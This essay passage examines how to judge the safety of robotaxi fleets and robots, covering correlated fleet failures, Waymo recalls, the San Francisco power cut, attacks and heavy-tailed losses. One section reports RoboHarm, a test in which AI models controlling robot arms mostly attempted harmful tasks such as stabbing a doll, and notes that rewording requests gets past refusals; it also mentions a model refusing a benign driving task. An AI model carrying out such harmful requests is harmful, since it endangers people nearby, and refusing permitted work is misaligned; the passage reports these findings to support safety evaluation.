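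Wider safety margins cover small errors in the assumptions. If a car's brakes might be 20% weaker than expected, the software can allow 25% more braking distance, since braking distance is inversely proportional to the braking rate. Wider margins also slow traffic and cause more needless braking. No practical margin would cover a pedestrian thrown sideways at an unknown speed by another car.

Recordings from the road can show which assumptions are wrong. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a framework with one monitor that compares different perception models and another that flags unfamiliar objects or behaviour. Both trigger recordings that developers can use for retraining. The researchers have so far tested the monitors separately and only qualitatively, so the study gives no miss rate.

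### The dispute over unknown hazards

Supporters of a statistical safety case hold that crash records can establish whether a car is safe enough. A crash rate includes crashes from causes that nobody predicted, so it measures the total risk without anyone having to list the assumptions. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves as the source of a popular version of this view, that cars should be deployed once they are 10% safer than human drivers. The human crash rate also includes crashes from mistakes that nobody foresaw.

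Koopman and Widen do not accept early statistics as proof that automated cars cause less harm than human drivers. Those statistics mainly reflect less serious crashes, and it is unclear how well these predict fatal ones. Machine-learning software can also fail in situations unlike its training data, sometimes in many cars at once. A forecast that treats crashes as random, independent events does not account for such failures.

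The Cruise crash was the company's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Under the rule of three, five million miles without one would have given an upper limit of 0.6 such injuries per million miles, and a single injury does not contradict that limit. But nothing in the earlier miles had shown that a car might drag someone after stopping.

The disagreement depends largely on how much harm could come from events that have not happened yet. If a certain kind of fatal crash has never occurred in Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 3 in 271 million miles. At $14.2 million per death, such crashes could cause up to 16 cents of harm a mile, almost twice the 8.4 cents of total remaining harm in the earlier cost example, though the true figure may be close to zero. It is reasonable to accept the record if serious new hazards seem unlikely, but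 anyone who expects them needs other evidence.

Incident reports can provide some of that evidence. If a fleet has recorded 1,000 incidents, and 50 of them were each the only one of their kind, a standard estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%. A developer can track whether this estimate falls as the fleet drives further, though it can rise again when the fleet moves to a new city or receives new software. The estimate depends on how finely the developer sorts the incidents, and it does not predict how severe a new kind will be.

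## Failures that strike many machines at once or have no clear limit

Expected value is a suitable measure of risk for ordinary collisions because the harm from each one is bounded and most have separate causes. If a region has about 10,000 unrelated crashes a year, the total typically varies by only about 100, so the average is a good forecast. An insurer can charge each owner the expected loss plus a margin and be almost certain of covering the claims. This reasoning fails when one fault can affect a whole fleet on the same day.

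### Two fleets with the same average

Waymo has over 3,800 vehicles, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico. Two hypothetical fleets of 3,800 cars could both average one crash every ten days but differ in how the crashes happen. In the first, each car has a separate 1-in-38,000 chance of crashing each day. In the second, there is a 1-in-38,000 chance each day that a shared software fault makes every car crash.

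| Over ten years | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected crashes | 365 | 365 |
| Chance of no crashes at all | almost zero | 91% |
| Worst day | almost certainly 2 or 3 crashes | 9% chance of 3,800 crashes |

Real fleets fall between these extremes. If N cars each have a daily crash probability p, and the correlation between any two cars' crashes is ρ, then

variance of daily crashes = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

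The correlation is 0 in the first fleet and 1 in the second, so the second fleet's variance is 3,800 times as large. Even a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the variance by 39.

The net-benefit formula treats the two fleets alike if every crash costs the same. But 3,800 crashes in one day would probably do more harm than 3,800 spread over a century, because ambulances and hospitals could not cope. Simultaneous crashes would also be much harder to insure. At $100,000 a crash, each fleet's crashes cost an average of $3.65 million a year, but the second fleet's insurer might have to pay $380 million at once, or 104 years of expected losses.

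A good safety record is also weaker evidence of safety for the second fleet. Ten years without a crash gives 13.9 million car-days. If the cars fail independently, the rule of three puts the daily risk to each car below about 1 in 4.6 million. If they all fail together, the fleet has had only 3,650 independent trials, one for each day, so the limit is about 1 in 1,200, which is 3,800 times as high.

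### Shared faults in recall records

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes that were closed for construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A month earlier, five cars in Phoenix had driven past ramp closure signs into construction zones in a single day. Waymo recalled all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

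All of those vehicles had the fault, but only a few made the mistake, because most were not near a closed lane. A shared fault causes a mass failure only when many cars encounter its trigger at about the same time. Roadworks affect the few cars that pass them, while a storm, a power cut or a faulty map update can affect hundreds.

Shared software also lets a company respond faster than millions of separate drivers could. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a 40 mph road and slowed down, but still drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on the same day, Waymo stopped all 3,791 affected vehicles from driving at times and places with a high risk of such flooding.

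### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco and disabled its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog and left some cars waiting in traffic. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports, so cars could lose contact with remote staff.

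The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. In *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, Jacobs puts the whole Bay Area fleet at just over 800, so the higher figure probably counts stops rather than vehicles. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

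City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups. It then began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out.

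A simple calculation shows how a backlog can stop much of a fleet. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty for its entire fleet. When requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them, the number of cars still moving settles at about

staff × time between requests ÷ time to answer.

Suppose all 70 staff serve 800 cars in San Francisco and each answer takes one minute. If each moving car sends a request once an hour, only about 13 cars are waiting at any moment. If each sends one every five minutes, about 350 cars keep moving and 450 stand still. Reducing the requests to one every ten minutes would leave about 100 standing still. Better onboard decisions can therefore prevent a mass failure even if they hardly change the safety of any single car.

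### When a safe stop becomes a hazard

The safety checks described earlier treat a car as safe once it has stopped in a permitted place, because it will not hit anyone. Other drivers can usually get around one stopped car, but hundreds can block every route to a hospital or a fire. The harm then depends on where all the cars are, which a check on a single car does not cover.

Stopped robotaxis can also block one another. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, points out that this happened during the power cut, so clearing the street could have required moving the cars in a particular order. That is difficult if the software and remote staff handle each car separately.

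In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that after this failure, regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants companies to have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by CBS News, instead blames regulators for requiring a mobile connection, and says the cars could have pulled over without one.

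Extra staff would help with a backlog, but not if the mobile network fails. Cars that can clear the road on their own would help in both cases, but a mistake in their software could make many of them choose the same bad place to stop. An operator could test both solutions by cutting off the remote connection to a group of cars on a closed track.

Fixing one trigger of mass failures does not remove the others. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display left dozens of Waymo cars stranded in San Francisco's Presidio district, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing. Nobody was hurt, although one car with passengers drove over a lit firework.

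### Attackers choose the rare case

Crash records measure how often dangerous situations arise in ordinary driving. An attacker can create such a situation on purpose. If f(x) is the chance that a machine causes harm in situation x, ordinary driving measures

average risk = Σ P(x) f(x),

where P(x) is how often the situation occurs. An attacker who can choose any situation will look for the highest f(x). If a car fails in one scene out of a million, the average risk is one in a million, but the risk from someone who can recreate that scene is close to 100%. More ordinary driving would make the average more precise without reducing the risk from the attacker.

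In July 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States after security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could interfere with a Jeep's engine and brakes from miles away. If those vehicles had each driven 10,000 miles without such an attack, the rule of three would have put the attack rate below one per 4.7 billion miles. But that figure would not have shown what could happen once someone found the flaw and wanted to use it.

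In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a similar flaw in several walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. An attacker could take control of one robot, which could then infect others nearby, so the failures of separate robots would not be independent.

Developers can still estimate how much time, money and access an attack requires. Better security raises these requirements and deters some attackers. But the estimate can suddenly become outdated, because one person who finds an easier method can share it with everyone.

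### Harmful instructions to robot arms

An attacker may be able to misuse a robot that follows spoken or written instructions just by asking, without breaking into its software. In September 2026, the company Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test of whether AI models controlling a pair of robot arms would refuse dangerous requests. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that the five tasks included stabbing a baby doll, putting a screwdriver in a toaster and placing a power bank in a pot of water. The researchers gave the instructions directly, without trying to trick the models. Each model received each instruction 20 times, so the table gives its results out of 100.

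| Model | Refused on safety grounds | Attempted the task | Completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 71 | 6 |

All 20 of Fable's refusals concerned the doll. The doll instruction was the only one that named a violent act, and its scene was the only one with a human-like target, so the test cannot show which of the two led to the refusals. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* notes that MolmoAct2 cannot refuse in words. Its completion rate was low because it lacked skill, not because it was cautious.

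The chance of harm from such a request is

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success if attempted).

If a model attempted the tasks as often as MolmoAct2 but was as skilled as Astra, it would complete about 44% of them instead of 6%. Better robot software could therefore increase this risk even if it made accidents less common.

The test used only five scenes, with one wording for each instruction, so it cannot predict how often robots in homes would obey harmful requests. About 8% of the trials ended early because an arm overheated, and the researchers counted most of those as failed attempts. Excluding all trials that ended this way raises Astra's completion rate among its attempts from 61.9% to 64.5%.

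Refusals also depend on how a request is worded. Ramabadran and colleagues report that Astra, which attempted nearly all the harmful tasks, at first refused to drive the Corolla in an empty parking lot and agreed only after they reworded the task. An attacker can try different wordings until one works, and that wording may then work on every robot with the same model.

In an article from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, Lindahl (2025) describes tests in which several language models judged it acceptable for a robot to brandish a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers. The researchers warn that such models should not be the only systems controlling robots in factories, care work or homes.

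### When the loss has no agreed ceiling

A developer who wants the expected cost of a mass failure needs a probability for every possible size of loss, including losses larger than any on record. Suppose that each incident costs at least $1 million, and that

P(loss > x) = (1 ÷ x)^α,

where x is in millions of dollars. The exponent α sets how quickly larger losses become less likely. The expected loss is α/(α − 1) million dollars if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

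| Exponent α | Chance of a loss above $1 billion | Expected loss | Expected loss if $1 billion is the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32,000 | $3.0 million | $2.9 million |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | $11 million | $6.0 million |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | infinite | $7.9 million |

Past incidents may not reveal which row is right. If 100 recorded losses gave an estimate of 1.1 for α, the 95% interval would run from about 0.9 to 1.3. The expected loss could then be about $4 million or infinite.

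The economist Martin Weitzman made a general version of this argument in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). With limited data, nobody can be sure how variable the outcomes are, which makes extreme outcomes more likely than under a simple bell curve. He also assumed that each further loss matters more as people approach destitution. Under these assumptions, the expected loss has no limit. An analyst can make it finite by setting a maximum loss, but the result then depends heavily on that maximum.

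William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but argued that the result is infinite only under special conditions. Extreme outcomes must be likely enough, and the harm to people's welfare must grow without limit as their consumption approaches zero.

Nordhaus's objection is stronger for a robotaxi fleet than for the climate, because the number of crashes a fleet can cause is limited. If each of 3,800 cars killed five people, 19,000 people would die, a loss of about $270 billion at the official US value of a statistical life. But this ceiling leaves out indirect harm, such as deaths in fires that firefighters cannot reach. The expected loss also depends on how likely such a failure is. A 1-in-10,000 chance per year gives an expected loss of $27 million a year, and a 1-in-a-million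 chance gives $270,000.

### Expected value or the worst case

A developer can keep using expected value but assign weights to several assumptions about α. With a 90% weight on α = 2 and 10% on α = 1.1, the expected loss in the example is $2.9 million. This method uses all the available evidence, including evidence that a disaster is unlikely, and gives a figure to compare with the cost of prevention. But small changes in the weights can greatly change the result. Moving one percentage point from α = 2 to α = 1.01 adds $1 million, and no experiment could show whether that change is correct.

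A worst-case rule avoids this problem by choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, and it makes sense against an attacker who is trying to cause the worst outcome. But the rule ignores all other outcomes, so it can reject a large and nearly certain benefit because of an extremely unlikely disaster. The result also depends on which disasters the developer has thought of.

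The rule might keep the whole robotaxi fleet parked to prevent the 19,000 deaths. Suppose each of the 3,800 cars drives 50,000 miles a year and causes 80% less harm than a human driver, as in the earlier cost example. Replacing human drivers then prevents about $64 million of harm a year. Parking the fleet would reduce expected harm only if the chance of the disaster were above about 1 in 4,200 a year. Anyone who thinks the chance is far lower has a strong reason to reject the rule, but a few years of driving cannot show whether the chance is that low.

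### Limits on the size of the harm

A developer can restrict what the machines can do instead of estimating the tail. Some restrictions reduce the largest possible loss, while others only make a loss less likely.

| Restriction | Largest possible loss | Probability of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Speed cap enforced by separate hardware | lower for each crash | lower |
| Maximum number of cars in one area | lower in that area | about the same for each car |
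| Staged software updates | lower during the rollout | lower afterwards, if the fault appears early |
| Separate shutdown path | the same if it fails | lower |
| No driving when floods are likely | the same | lower |
| Training the model to refuse | the same | lower |

A speed cap limits the damage whatever the cause of the crash. Reducing a car's top speed from 50 to 30 km/h removes 64% of its maximum kinetic energy. The main drawback is slower travel on every trip, including the vast majority that would have been safe anyway. A cap also has to apply to the car's actual speed as well as the commanded speed. In the parking-lot trial, one model issued a command for 1 m/s and the Corolla reached 2.8 m/s. Ramabadran and colleagues rejected any command above 3.5 m/s, and a second check would have disconnected the model if the measured speed had stayed above 6 m/s for half a second.

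Limits on a robot arm's speed and force reduce injuries from a direct blow, but they do not limit the damage from a fire, which an arm could start by slowly and gently dropping a power bank into water. Keeping dangerous objects out of the arm's reach limits the loss more reliably, but a kitchen robot that can't touch a knife or a hot pan is much less useful.

With staged updates, a company installs new software on a few cars first. If it starts with 38 of its 3,800 cars, a fault in the new version can at first affect only those 38. Suppose the fault causes a failure once in 1,000 car-days. A one-week trial on 38 cars has only a 23% chance of revealing it, while a two-week trial on 380 cars has a 99.5% chance. A fault that appears only during a citywide power cut would probably pass both trials and reach the whole fleet.

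Releasing an update in stages also delays repairs, which is dangerous if attackers are already using a flaw. A company can reduce the risk by restricting the cars until they have the new software. For the construction-zone recall, Waymo took from 16 to 29 June to update every car and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

A separate shutdown path stops the machine without relying on its main software. On a robot arm, it can be a circuit that cuts power to the motors. Such a circuit is simple to test and doesn't have to interpret instructions, but a person or sensor must still trigger it in time, and cutting the power could drop a heavy load. For a robotaxi fleet, a command that stops every car could repeat the San Francisco gridlock, and an attacker could try to use it. Separate commands for each district would reduce both risks, but stopping every car would take longer if a fault affected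 the whole fleet.

Someone still has to judge what speed, number of cars or size of first stage to allow. But a developer can make these choices without agreement on the probability of a disaster, and a physical limit on losses makes disagreement about that probability matter less. In the earlier table, if physical limits kept every loss below $1 billion, the expected loss per incident would be between $2.0 million and $7.9 million for all four exponents. A measure that prevented one such incident would be worth buying at $1 million but not at $10 million, whichever exponent was right. An insurance policy with a $1 billion limit would not have this effect, because the harm could still exceed the insurer's maximum payment.
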